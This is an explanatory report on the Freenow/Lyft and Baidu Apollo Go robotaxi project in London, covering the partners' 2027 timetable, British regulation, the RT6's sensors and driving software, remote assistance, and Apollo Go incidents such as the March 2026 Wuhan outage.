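# The Freenow and Baidu Apollo Go robotaxi project in London

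## The London project, its companies and its timetable

Freenow, a European taxi app, and Apollo Go, the robotaxi business of the Chinese technology company Baidu, are preparing to sell rides in self-driving cars in London. A robotaxi carries paying passengers while software drives, with or without a trained person on board who can take over. Freenow belongs to Lyft, an American ride-hailing company. On 22 October 2026 the three companies showed Londoners the car they intend to use, an electric model called the Apollo RT6. They have been testing it with a person on board since 28 July on public roads in Brent, a borough in north-west London. In 2027 they want to run it with nobody at the wheel and open a commercial service.

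The service has no confirmed launch date and depends on regulatory approval, according to EconoTimes's report on the October event, *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). *Baidu teste ses robotaxis à Londres avant 2027* (Tessier, 2026), a French account of the same event, adds that the partners did not give full details of how the service would operate. Danny O'Gorman, Freenow's general manager in the UK, said the companies had not yet settled how many cars to run, but suggested that the number might be in the tens within a year or two.

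Both accounts are press reports. The companies' own description of the project is in a release that Lyft (2026) published on the day the Brent tests began. In it, Freenow and Baidu promised to welcome "public riders in these vehicles starting in 2027", but did not promise that the driver's seat would be empty. By October the stated goal was the much harder one of running cars without onboard drivers during 2027.

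### Who does what

Baidu was founded in 2000 and is best known for its search engine. Its Apollo Go cars already carry passengers in cities across China. EVwire, an electric-vehicle news service, reports that the fleet has driven more than 330 million kilometres under automated control, over 220 million of them fully driverless. ArenaEV's *Baidu's Apollo Go starts testing robotaxis in London with Freenow by Lyft* puts the number of rides at 22 million by April 2026.

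Practically all of the 220 million driverless kilometres come from places where traffic keeps to the right, which is a reason not to treat the figure as a measure of how ready the car is for Brent. Apollo Go's first right-hand-drive market was Hong Kong, and according to ArenaEV, Apollo Go received a permit for fully driverless trials there only on 23 July 2026, five days before the Brent tests started. The Hong Kong trials were the first fully driverless trials in any right-hand-drive market.

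Freenow is based in Hamburg and operates in nine European markets and more than 180 cities. Its app offers taxis, scooters, bikes, public transport and private hire vehicles, which are licensed cars that passengers must book in advance rather than hail in the street like a black cab. When Lyft, which is based in San Francisco, bought Freenow, it gained a working European taxi business with drivers, customers and local managers. Those are most of what Lyft would need to deploy another company's robotaxis in London.

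Lyft will run the day-to-day operations and the marketplace, meaning the app and the matching of passengers to cars. In practice, Freenow does the local work for Lyft. Baidu, which built the driving software, will supply the RT6 and technical support. According to the trade news site TaxiPoint, Lyft is responsible for all operations, and Baidu also validates the technology.

Freenow plans to add the robotaxis to its existing fleet to form a hybrid network, in which its booking platform sends either a robotaxi or a car with a human driver. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, described this as human drivers and automated vehicles "working together" (quoted in Saha, 2025). According to the July release, passengers will get faster pickups as the number of vehicles on the platform rises. A fleet in the tens seems unlikely to change pickup times much in a city of London's size.

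Baidu also has a London partnership with Uber, Lyft's main rival, under a separate agreement made in 2025. Electrek's *Baidu’s Apollo Go begins London robotaxi testing with Uber and Lyft* reports that the Lyft deal covers Europe, that the Uber deal covers markets outside the United States and mainland China, and that the companies plan to deploy thousands of vehicles under each. London falls under both deals. Baidu can therefore enter the city through Uber as well as Freenow, whereas Freenow has no other source for the RT6.

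### Safety drivers, trials and pilots

Several terms from engineering and from British regulation recur in any discussion of the project, and newspapers use some of them loosely.

An automated driving system is the hardware and software in a vehicle that together perform the whole driving task: watching the road, deciding what to do, and working the steering, brakes and accelerator. Lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control don't qualify, because the person behind the wheel is still the driver. Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. For example, a system might be designed to work on dry suburban streets but not on a motorway in fog.

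The companies chose to start testing in Brent because it mixes urban and suburban streets. That choice does not show where, or in what weather, an RT6 could eventually drive alone. These limits will matter to passengers as much as to engineers, because two services could both launch in London in 2027 and truthfully call themselves driverless even if one covered a few quiet districts in daylight and the other covered most of the city at all hours.

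A safety driver, whom Freenow and Baidu call a "safety operator", is a trained person in the car who must be ready to take control. The London Assembly is the elected body that scrutinises the city's Mayor. Its January briefing, *Driverless cars in London* (2026), defines an automated vehicle as one that can drive itself for at least part of a journey with no individual controlling or monitoring it. In Brent, by contrast, somebody monitors the RT6 all the time. The tests can show how often that person has to step in, but that alone does not establish whether the car can do without them.

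The work in Brent is a trial, which in British usage means road testing with a safety driver. A pilot is an approved early deployment without one. Few people outside the field keep to this distinction. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow commercial services with no human on board for the first time. Fortune (2025) reported that companies would be able to "trial" these services, although they are pilots in the stricter sense. The opposite mistake is as common. TaxiPoint called Uber's London project with Baidu a "pilot" before Uber had confirmed whether the cars would have safety drivers.

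Uber already offers paid rides in London with a human in the driver's seat, in cars that use driving software from Wayve, a British start-up. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that these cars hold private hire licences, so the law requires a human in them. Britain opened a separate permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026, but it was still unused at the beginning of September.

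The Wayve cars affect how to read Freenow's promises. Freenow already has private hire vehicles on its platform. If it could license an RT6 as one, it could carry members of the public in 2027 with a safety driver in the front. That would keep the promise in the July release but miss the goal the companies stated in October. Anyone checking on the project at the end of next year would need to find out whether Freenow had met the October goal or only the July promise.

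Different authorities also oversee the two kinds of service. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) states plainly that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, has no say over the testing of automated vehicles. Transport for London does license ordinary taxis and private hire vehicles, and the government can issue a permit for a driverless passenger service only with its consent. Freenow and Lyft reported "extensive discussions" with Transport for London and the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles before the tests began. These discussions were not approvals, and the tests did not need Transport for London's consent.

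### From the first agreement to the 2027 target

Lyft acquired Freenow in July 2025. A month later it signed the European agreement with Baidu, which targeted Germany and the UK first. EqualOcean's *Chinese Robotaxis Could Hit UK Roads in 2026* paraphrases the tentative language of the time as a plan by Lyft to "explore" deploying driverless taxis in the two countries.

The plan for London became definite on 22 December 2025, when Lyft and Uber both announced that they would bring Apollo Go cars to the city. Risher wrote on X that London passengers would be "the first in the region" to experience them. He said that, if regulators agreed, an initial fleet of dozens would begin testing in 2026, "with plans to scale to hundreds from there". Uber spoke of giving Londoners another way to travel in the coming year, and its tests were expected to start in the first half of 2026.

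Some press coverage went well beyond what the companies had announced. Houghton (2025), in the London listings magazine Time Out, wrote that driverless cabs would be on the city's streets as soon as 2026. Lyft and Uber had announced only testing for that year, which is a trial rather than a pilot, and both needed regulatory approval.

The tests began on 28 July 2026. Freenow and Baidu announced the start in Brent, and Uber said that Apollo Go vehicles were now on public roads in London too, as TechNode reported in *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). Baidu said this was the first time a Chinese autonomous vehicle had been tested on the city's roads. Lyft began tests in 2026, as it had promised. Uber started about four weeks after its target period ended. That is a short delay for a project like this, but it came at the easiest stage, when every car had a human in it and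 no passenger permit was needed.

The fleet is harder to follow, because the public statements do not count the same thing.

| When | Statement on the size of the fleet |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Risher: dozens of cars to begin testing in 2026, then hundreds, with no date for the hundreds |
| July 2026 | Lyft's release on the start of testing: no number |
| October 2026 | O'Gorman: no firm figure, possibly tens of vehicles over the next year or two |

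TaxiPoint reported that Lyft had placed an initial order of dozens of vehicles for mapping and testing in London in 2026, but the order does not show how many were on the road. *Lyft and Baidu start testing robotaxis in London* (Dent, 2026) reported that dozens of RT6s were taking part when the tests started, a figure that is not in Lyft's own announcement. If Dent's number is right, O'Gorman's estimate implies that the fleet will hardly grow before late 2027 or 2028. If the true number in July was smaller, the dozens that Risher expected to start testing in 2026 are arriving more slowly than he suggested. Either way, the growth to hundreds now falls beyond the period that Freenow's own manager is willing to discuss. Risher never gave a date for the hundreds, so Lyft has not broken a promise, but the ambition for the next two years is plainly small.

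The July release also reported strong demand. Freenow had commissioned a survey of 3,001 people from the polling firm Censuswide in March 2026, and 58% of the Londoners surveyed said they would be likely to try an autonomous vehicle. Only 48% of respondents said they had never ridden in one, so up to about half the sample claimed to have done so, although no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe. Some of them may have taken a robotaxi in San Francisco or Beijing. It seems more likely that many were thinking of something else, perhaps a driverless train or a car with driver assistance, in which case it is unclear what kind of vehicle the 58% had in mind.

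The companies' release gives 2027 as the year for public rides without stating any conditions, though it ends with the usual legal warning that statements about Lyft's plans for autonomous vehicles may turn out wrong. UKTN's *Lyft’s Freenow and Baidu begin AV testing in London* (2026) more accurately described the target as subject to regulatory approvals. *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026), a New York Times story from early September carried by the Irish Times, described the Baidu and Freenow tests as still at an early stage and reported that analysts expected wider approval in 2027 or 2028.

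In June 2025 the government expected the public to be able to book driverless pilot services from spring 2026. It planned a wider rollout from the second half of 2027 under the Automated Vehicles Act, which sets up Britain's full approval system. The first date has passed without a driverless taxi service in London. If the second holds, Freenow and Baidu would have to use the pilot scheme for any driverless launch in the first half of 2027. If they waited for the full system, they would have at most six months to get through a new approval process and still meet their 2027 target.

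## The RT6 vehicle and how it drives itself

Baidu designed the Apollo RT6 specifically as a robotaxi. The Chinese manufacturer Jiangling Motors builds it, according to IoT World Today's *Baidu Self-Driving Taxis Approved to Operate in Hong Kong*. Baidu classes its driving system as level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means the system does all the driving within its operational design domain and nobody has to be ready to take over.

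### Body, seats and price

When Baidu unveiled the car in July 2022, it planned to put it into service in 2023 and eventually to run tens of thousands of them (Baidu, 2022). The launch came later than planned, and CarNewsChina's *Baidu Apollo RT6 launches* (2024) described the car as ready for the streets of Wuhan in May 2024.

The RT6 is 4.76 metres long, about the length of a mid-sized family SUV, and has a flat floor, sliding doors and 1.05 metres of legroom in the back, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Baidu unveils next-generation autonomous vehicle for robotaxi operation* (2022). Sliding doors suit London, where a hinged door can swing into a passing cyclist. PostBus, a Swiss bus operator that is testing RT6s, puts the capacity at three passengers, while Fintech News Switzerland puts it at four, which may include a front seat. Baidu Apollo's product page, *Apollo Automotive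 Robot*, gives neither a battery capacity nor a range, so it is hard to estimate how much of a working day an RT6 would spend charging.

In 2022 Baidu put the cost of each car at 250,000 yuan, then about $37,000. At the 2024 launch it displayed an invoice for 204,600 yuan ($28,350), 18% less. CarNewsChina noted that this was under half the cost of the previous generation. Electric Vehicle Web's *We check out the Apollo RT6 autonomous taxi* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 200,000 yuan, or £22,058. These are all Chinese prices, and a working car in Brent must cost more once Baidu has shipped it, certified it and mapped the streets for it.

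### Sensors and computers

The RT6 carries several kinds of sensor because each has weaknesses. Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light and produces a precise three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves, so it works better in rain and fog and measures speed directly, but it gives a coarser picture. Only cameras detect colour, which the car needs to read traffic lights and brake lights. Ultrasonic sensors cover the last few metres around the bodywork.

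Baidu has changed the RT6's mix of sensors since 2022. The original design had eight lidars, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Baidu reveals low-cost Level 4 AV for 2023 deployment on Apollo Go*. Four in the roof looked in all directions, and four lower down covered blind spots, where they could detect low objects and vehicles cutting in at the last moment (42HOW, *This time Baidu won*, 2022). Kumar's *How safe are driverless cars in Dubai?* found only four lidars on the cars Baidu was testing in Dubai in 2025.

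| Date | Lidars | Other sensors | Total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 8 | 6 radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors, 12 cameras | 38 | Inside Autonomous Vehicles |
| May 2024 | 5 | – | 40, in seven categories | CarNewsChina |
| 2025, Dubai | 4 | 6 radars, 12 cameras | – | Kumar |

The price fell over the same period, probably in part because the car had fewer lidars. Some reports still use old figures, such as Electric Vehicle Web, which gave the 2022 count for the cars now in Switzerland. Lyft did not list the London cars' sensors in its July release. Liang Zhang, a Baidu manager, told Kumar that the company had changed only the software for Dubai's traffic, and the hardware there was the same as in China. The cars in Brent therefore most likely have four or five lidars too.

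Apollo Go's entry in *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a report by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists a maximum sensor detection range of 440 metres. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour takes about 33 seconds to cover that distance. On an ordinary London street, the maximum range hardly matters because bends and parked vans block the view at much shorter distances.

Two onboard computers process the data. Together they can perform 1,200 trillion operations per second (TOPS), compared with 800 for the car's 2021 predecessor (Li, 2022). If that capacity is split equally, a car that loses one computer has about 600 TOPS left. That should be enough to stop safely, but Baidu has to show that it is.

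### From sensor data to steering

The driving software turns sensor readings into movements of the steering, brakes and motor many times a second. Baidu built the current version around the Apollo Autonomous Driving Foundation Model (ADFM), which it introduced in May 2024. ADFM is a set of large neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Baidu's public descriptions are brief, but all cars that drive with lidar and a stored map follow much the same sequence of steps.

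The car must first work out where it is. Satellite positioning can be several metres out between tall buildings, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The software therefore compares what the lidars and cameras detect, such as kerbs, walls and lamp posts, with a detailed map that the company made beforehand. A good match gives the car's position to within roughly ten centimetres. Between matches, the software tracks the car's movement using motion sensors and wheel rotation. The map also provides information the sensors can't measure, such as where each lane leads.

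The software next detects and tracks objects. Detection picks out the objects in a single set of readings, such as a van and a pedestrian. Tracking links those detections over time, so that the software treats the van in this reading and the van a tenth of a second ago as one vehicle with a speed and a direction. If tracking fails, the software may count a pedestrian who walks behind a parked car and comes out the other side as two people, with no record of earlier movement for either.

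The software uses the tracks to predict what each road user will do over the next few seconds. A cyclist approaching a junction may go straight on or turn, so the software gives each possibility a probability.

The planner then produces a trajectory, which is a path with a time for each point. It compares many candidates and scores each for collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, comfort and progress. These aims conflict, so the car will wait at junctions and hold up traffic if the developers weight safety margins very heavily, and force its way into traffic if they weight progress too heavily. Finally, a controller converts the chosen trajectory into a steering angle and an amount of braking or power, measures how far the car has drifted from the plan, and corrects it.

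Baidu's descriptions suggest that it has merged some of these steps and kept others apart. An Apollo Go spokesperson quoted by Self Driving Cars 360 described two models inside ADFM. The perception model handles both detection and tracking, and the planning model handles both prediction and obstacle avoidance. Grouping prediction with planning makes sense because other drivers react partly to what the robotaxi does. Baidu Apollo says human driving data helps the system generate "more natural and safer trajectories", so the planner learns at least partly by imitation. A third model, trained on images and text, interprets unusual street scenes to help the car avoid detours and congestion.

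Localisation and control look more like separate modules. Baidu publishes a version of its software for outside developers, called the Apollo Open Platform. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, release 10.0 has separate modules for perception, localisation, and planning and control, and ADFM improves their core algorithms. A program called CyberRT passes data between the modules within microseconds, partly by letting them read the same memory instead of making copies. The robotaxis may not use the same arrangement. It is also unclear whether Baidu trains the perception and planning models separately or together, which would let planning errors correct what the perception model learns.

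When a car with separate modules makes a mistake, engineers can check whether it failed to detect a cyclist, for example, or detected the cyclist but predicted the wrong path. Joint training often makes driving smoother because less information is lost between steps, but the cause of an error is harder to isolate.

### Two vehicles on a street wide enough for one

Many residential streets in London have cars parked along both sides and a single usable lane between them. Suppose an RT6 is driving down one at 20 miles per hour, or 8.9 metres per second, when a van turns in 60 metres ahead and comes towards it at the same speed. There is a gap in the parked cars on the RT6's left, 25 metres away. If neither vehicle slows down, they will meet in about 3.4 seconds.

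The map marks this as a two-way street but can't show where people have parked today, so the lidars have to measure the width of the lane and the length of the gap. Meanwhile, the perception model detects the van and tracks it for long enough to estimate its speed.

Predicting what the van will do is harder. British drivers are expected to give way when the parked cars are on their own side, but here cars are parked on both sides, and no rule determines who goes first. The van driver may keep coming, or may stop and flash the headlights, which in Britain usually means "you go". The software might initially estimate a 70% probability that the van will keep coming.

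At that probability, pulling into the gap is the better plan, but the RT6 has little time to choose it. Stopping distance is the speed multiplied by the reaction delay, plus the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, the RT6 needs 24.4 metres to stop, just within the 25 available. If the software waits one more second to see what the van does, the car must brake at about 3.4 metres per second squared, which passengers would notice.

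The controller now brakes and steers left into the gap, and the cycle keeps repeating. If the van stops too and the planner waits until the van's next move is certain, neither vehicle will move. If the RT6 moves off at the same moment as the van, they will block each other and one will have to reverse, possibly towards a car that has come up behind. A human driver usually settles this by creeping forward and watching how the other driver reacts. An RT6 can do the same if its planner accounts for how its own movement changes the van's likely behaviour. When that fails, the car may need advice from a person working remotely.

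There is little evidence that the RT6 handles such meetings well. Helen Pan, who runs Baidu Apollo's autonomous driving business in the United States, lists "Confident Navigation on Narrow Roads" among the car's abilities in her slides *Reimagining Mobility* but gives no figures. Zhang told Kumar that at least 40 demonstration trips in Dubai had needed no intervention from the safety driver, but those trips were in areas such as Jumeirah and Festival City, where the roads are very different. A useful figure for Brent would be how many times per hundred narrow-street meetings the safety driver took over or the other driver had to back up.

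### When a part fails

A driverless car has no one on board to press the brake when the electronics fail, so Baidu duplicates the parts that matter. Its 2022 design had seven layers of redundancy. Baidu Apollo now lists ten, in three groups:

- The driving system has backups for perception, computing and precise location.
- The vehicle controls have backups for steering, braking and parking.
- The supporting systems have backups for the onboard network, cooling, power and the 5G mobile connection.

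How the car handles a failure depends on the part. If a camera fails, other cameras and the lidars may still cover the same area, but only another camera can replace one that reads traffic lights. Dirt is a more common problem, and the RT6 has a cleaning system for its sensors. If a computer fails, the other has to take over within a fraction of a second, with an up-to-date picture of the traffic. A backup for steering or braking has to be able to control the wheels by itself, using a power supply that the first fault has not cut off.

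Even then, the car may no longer be fit to finish the trip. A level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition when a trip "cannot or should not continue", according to a comparison of Apollo and the American robotaxi company Waymo by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre. This means the car must put itself somewhere reasonably safe without human help. Baidu Apollo says it has a six-layer strategy for this, based on millions of road scenarios, but does not set out the layers. Any car of this kind can slow down and finish the trip, pull over at the kerb, or stop in the lane if the fault is so serious that moving at all is dangerous. On the narrow street described above, stopping in the lane would block everyone, including an ambulance.

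The Apollo Go entry in the ITU report puts the probability of a system failure below 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, and compares the car with the C919, a Chinese airliner. The figure has no unit, so it could mean failures per hour, per kilometre or per trip. If it means per hour, Apollo Go's fleet hasn't driven enough to confirm it. At an average of 30 kilometres per hour, the fleet's 330 million kilometres come to about 11 million hours, far too few to demonstrate a rate below one failure per hundred million hours, even with no failures.

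The number presumably comes from multiplying failure rates. If a brake has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and its backup has the same chance, the probability of losing both is one in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. They aren't independent if the same software error is present in both computers, or if a service that every car relies on fails. In March 2026 more than 100 Apollo Go cars reportedly stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan after a system fault, according to The Standard's *Autonomous vehicles move closer to wider use in Hong Kong*. So many cars are very unlikely to have broken down independently on the same day, and duplicate parts inside each car do little to protect against a fault that all the cars share.

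### What has to change for Britain

The RT6's driving system was trained mostly on traffic in China, where vehicles keep to the right. Drivers there may generally turn right on a red light, so a system that simply mirrored this behaviour would turn left on red in London, which is illegal. Engineers can flip recorded images to create training data for left-hand traffic, but this reverses the writing on signs, so Baidu also needs real recordings of left-hand traffic. In London, right turns are harder because they cross oncoming traffic, and the car must drop passengers at the left-hand kerb.

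Roundabouts need particular attention because British traffic goes round them clockwise and gives way to vehicles from the right, and many London junctions have mini-roundabouts that are just a painted circle. Baidu faced a similar problem in Dubai. Kumar reported that roundabouts there follow very different rules from those in China, and that Baidu had to retrain its models on local data.

The software must also read British signs, including speed limits in miles per hour. Bus lanes are difficult because many operate only during the hours shown on a small roadside sign. Black cabs may use most of London's bus lanes, but private hire vehicles generally may not, so Baidu has to know how the law will treat an RT6 before the software can apply the sign correctly.

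The RT6 needs new maps before it can drive itself in a new area. In eastern Switzerland, Baidu and PostBus planned to start with mapping trips in late 2025, with safety drivers on board, according to Fintech News Switzerland. Electric Vehicle Web gives 1 June 2026 as the start date for open-road trials there, in an area of 80 square kilometres. Greater London is nearly twenty times as large, and its roadworks and temporary layouts quickly make maps outdated. Baidu therefore has good reason to start with one borough.

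### What carries over from Hong Kong

Hong Kong is the best preparation Apollo Go has had for London. Traffic there keeps to the left, roundabouts run clockwise, and road signs are based on British ones. Gasgoo's *Apollo Go Connects Hong Kong Airport Island to Tung Chung Across Districts* reported that Apollo Go changed its algorithms and strengthened its training there for these conditions. Keeping left, giving way to the right and turning across oncoming traffic are basic skills that should transfer to London. Electrek went further and wrote that what the company learns in Hong Kong goes "straight to other right-hand-drive markets, London included".

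Apollo Go's driverless tests in Hong Kong take place only on Airport Island, which Electrek called a small, controlled route. Testing began at the end of 2024 on roads near the airport, with one car at a time, a person on board and fixed hours, according to IoT World Today. In February 2026 the authorities let operators in a control centre monitor the cars as well. They approved tests with nobody on board in July, after examining test reports and inspecting the site several times, according to the Hong Kong Transport Department's *TD approves expansion of autonomous vehicles trial in North Lantau*. Apollo Go also tests in Kowloon East, where the streets are busier and more like London's, but always with a backup operator in the car.

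On a press ride in the summer of 2026, The Standard's reporter travelled for about seven minutes in autonomous mode on Airport Island in light traffic. The car paused before entering a roundabout and braked smoothly when another vehicle crossed in front of it. These are good signs, but the car did not have to compete for space with other vehicles, as parked cars force drivers to do in London.

Apollo Go's experience in Hong Kong is also limited. Electrek credited it with more than 240,000 kilometres there, but The Standard attributed the same figure to a government engineer who was describing the total testing distance in the city. Seven licences there cover 63 vehicles, of which 50 are Baidu passenger cars. Even if Apollo Go had driven the whole distance, it would be less than 0.1 per cent of what its fleet has driven worldwide.

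Past timetables give very different forecasts for London. Yicai Global's *Baidu's Apollo Launches World's First Foundation Model Supporting L4 Autonomous Driving* (2024) reported Baidu's Wang Yunpeng as saying that ADFM allowed driverless service in a new city within six months. Counting from the first tests in Brent, that would mean service by January 2027. In Dubai, road trials began in May 2025, and Electrek described a driverless commercial service there by late July 2026. The same interval would bring such a service to London by October 2027 at the latest. Hong Kong took nearly twenty months just to reach driverless tests on one island, which would put London's driverless tests in March 2028. Regulators set much of the pace in each city, so these intervals do not measure the software alone. Still, the six-month figure looks like a poor guide to a city with unfamiliar traffic rules, and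 Dubai and Hong Kong offer better ones.

### The steering wheel and the driver's seat

The London test cars have a steering wheel and must also have a driver's seat. In June 2026 the first of them were in the city awaiting certification, and would run with safety operators "behind the wheel", according to City AM's *Lyft bets black cabs and robotaxis can share London's streets*.

The steering wheel's position is less certain. IoT World Today described the Hong Kong programme as Baidu's first test of a right-hand-drive vehicle, but The Standard's reporter found the backup operator in a left-hand-drive seat. Cars in Hong Kong normally have the wheel on the right, so Apollo Go may not have built a right-hand-drive car for that market. The software doesn't need the wheel to be on a particular side, but a safety driver sitting on the left in London would be next to the kerb, with a worse view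 past a parked lorry into the oncoming lane.

Baidu designed the RT6 with a removable steering wheel. Li reported that in the 2022 version, a passenger seat, a desk or a vending machine could replace the driver's seat. In Switzerland, the plan is to remove the wheel once the service becomes fully autonomous, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Lyft's July release did not say whether the London cars would keep the wheel or the driver's seat.

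Even if the vehicle approval rules allow the RT6 to run without a steering wheel and pedals in 2027, there are practical reasons to keep them. The same car could run with a safety driver if permission for driverless service came late, and a recovery worker could drive a stranded RT6 away, so Freenow would not need another way to move it.

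## Remote assistance, breakdowns and Apollo Go's safety record

Sending someone to drive a stranded robotaxi away is slow, so operators first try to solve the problem remotely. In remote assistance, a person sends the car advice while the car drives itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a mobile connection. The difference matters in London because Britain's approval rules limit what remote staff may do.

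### How a person elsewhere helps the car

A driverless car usually needs help when its planner can't find a path that is both safe and legal. Roadworks may have closed the only lane, or a police officer may be waving traffic through a red light. Sometimes the obstacle is just another vehicle. In *Comparing Robotaxis*, a Stanford CIS article on Apollo and Waymo, Bryant Walker Smith described rides he took in Wuhan in early 2025. The Apollo Go cars seemed able to pick up passengers only at exact points on the road. If another vehicle was in the way, the robotaxi waited instead of stopping just behind it, and at one popular spot several robotaxis queued.

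When the software can't continue, it slows or stops the car and sends a request to a support centre. A worker there typically sees live video from the car's cameras, along with a diagram of the objects the software has detected and the route it had planned. The worker might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round a parked lorry. The software checks the suggestion against the car's sensor data and follows it if the path is clear.

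Waymo's remote assistance agents answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The software can use or reject their advice. A separate team deals with the emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

Apollo Go gave its remote staff more control, at least when Smith visited. He reported that a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support centre used controls like those in a car to steer, brake and accelerate. He could not tell whether or when this happened on his own trips. When he suspected it, the car drove more assertively and the steering wheel moved more gradually. On one congested motorway, the car got stuck between two streams of merging traffic, and he suspected that a remote driver freed it.

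Baidu has worked on remote driving since at least 2021, when it presented a 5G product that could guide vehicles around road closures, according to China Internet Watch. Smith's account is nearly two years old, so Apollo Go may work differently now. If it still works the way Smith described, Baidu would have to show British regulators that its cars can manage without a remote driver.

Delay is one reason to have remote staff advise a car rather than drive it. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American support centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car travelling at 20 miles per hour covers 2.2 metres in 250 milliseconds. A remote driver would see the road 250 milliseconds late, and a braking command would take just as long to reach the car. Together, these delays would add about 4.5 metres to the stopping distance, on top of the distance covered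 while the driver reacts. Delay matters much less for advice, because the car still monitors the road and can brake by itself.

The two methods also differ when the connection drops. A car that only receives advice is still driving itself, so it can carry on or make its own safe stop. A remotely driven car has to take back control at once, perhaps halfway through a manoeuvre that its software had already failed to plan. Smith did not know what an Apollo Go car would do if its remote driver failed to respond. If waiting would leave the car in an unreasonably dangerous position, he said, level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over, was arguably a more accurate label than level 4.

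*Baidu starts paid robotaxi service in China* gives Baidu's ratio as two or three cars per remote monitor, but it dates from when Baidu claimed 32 million kilometres of driving, less than a tenth of today's total. A current figure would help to show how much support the software needs. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. This suggests that most of its cars need no help most of the time, but Waymo would have very few agents to respond if the whole fleet needed help at once.

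### The night the cars stopped in Wuhan

Apollo Go's fleet in Wuhan needed help all at once on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports of robotaxis blocking the roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, the police attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure and said nobody had been hurt. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were involved, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

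No one was injured, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentioned online videos in which other vehicles had run into the backs of stationary robotaxis. The doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online.

Wang interviewed Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and about 30 minutes passed before an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the reason. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. The trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

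Another passenger reached an agent much faster. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the aftermath, repeats his account. The car's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, he pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and let him get out.

If all 100 cars in a fleet stopped at once and each needed five minutes of one worker's time, a support centre with one worker for every 43 cars would have two or three people on duty, and they would need well over three hours to reach the last car. With one worker for every two or three cars, it would take about 12 minutes. Apollo Go's staffing that night is not public, so the calculation cannot explain Lu's wait, but a company that saves money by employing fewer remote staff accepts longer waits in a fleet-wide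 failure.

Baidu had still not published a cause by 5 September, according to FintecDaily. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days after the stoppage, states as fact that the cars stopped where they were because they had lost their link to the cloud. This explanation fits the messages passengers received, but neither Baidu nor the police have confirmed it.

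If the explanation is right, the design had a serious weakness, because a car that loses its connection to remote help should still be able to pull over, as Zhu said the cars should ideally have done. The RT6's backup 5G connection would not help if the service at the other end had failed.

Waymo has had a comparable problem. Its cars stopped in San Francisco in December 2025 after a power cut knocked out traffic lights, according to FintecDaily. Engineers can at least reproduce an outside trigger like that in a test. In Wuhan, the fault seems to have been in Baidu's own systems, so outsiders can't judge how likely it is to recur until the company explains it.

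Customer service staff initially told Jiemian News, Wang's publication, that the Wuhan service had resumed, but on 1 April they confirmed that Apollo Go had stopped taking bookings across the city. The Chinese government then halted new licences for level 4 vehicles, which also blocked expansion by Baidu's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). By 23 July China was allowing permits again, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). The tests in Brent began five days later.

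In August, after about four months without service, people in some of Wuhan's outer districts could book Apollo Go cars again. FintecDaily described a cautious restart that avoided the crowded centre. In one district the app accepted bookings, but users waited a long time without getting a car.

China has also drafted a mandatory national standard, and the version completed in June says automated driving systems must be able to respond sensibly by themselves when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. It matters for London whether the RT6 depends on the same kind of connection as the cars in Wuhan.

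### A pit in Chongqing and a pedestrian in Wuhan

On 6 August 2025 an Apollo Go car with one passenger fell into a construction pit in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing in south-western China. The passenger was unhurt, and local people rescued her with a ladder, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China, raising safety concerns* (2025), which relied on Chinese media reports. The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* gives the depth as three metres. Witnesses said that barricades and warning signs surrounded the pit, but it was unclear whether the car had hit a barrier.

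Nobody has established the cause publicly. Lidar has difficulty detecting holes because it senses surfaces, and a pit seen from a distance is mostly a gap in the data. Barriers and signs are much easier to detect. If they were standing where the witnesses said, the car failed to avoid a marked hole, which human drivers nearly always manage and which it would have to do every day among London's many roadworks.

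The other accident happened in Wuhan in July 2024, when an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light. Images showed the person sitting on the road in front of the car, according to ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China*. Most online comments supported Baidu, saying the pedestrian had broken the law.

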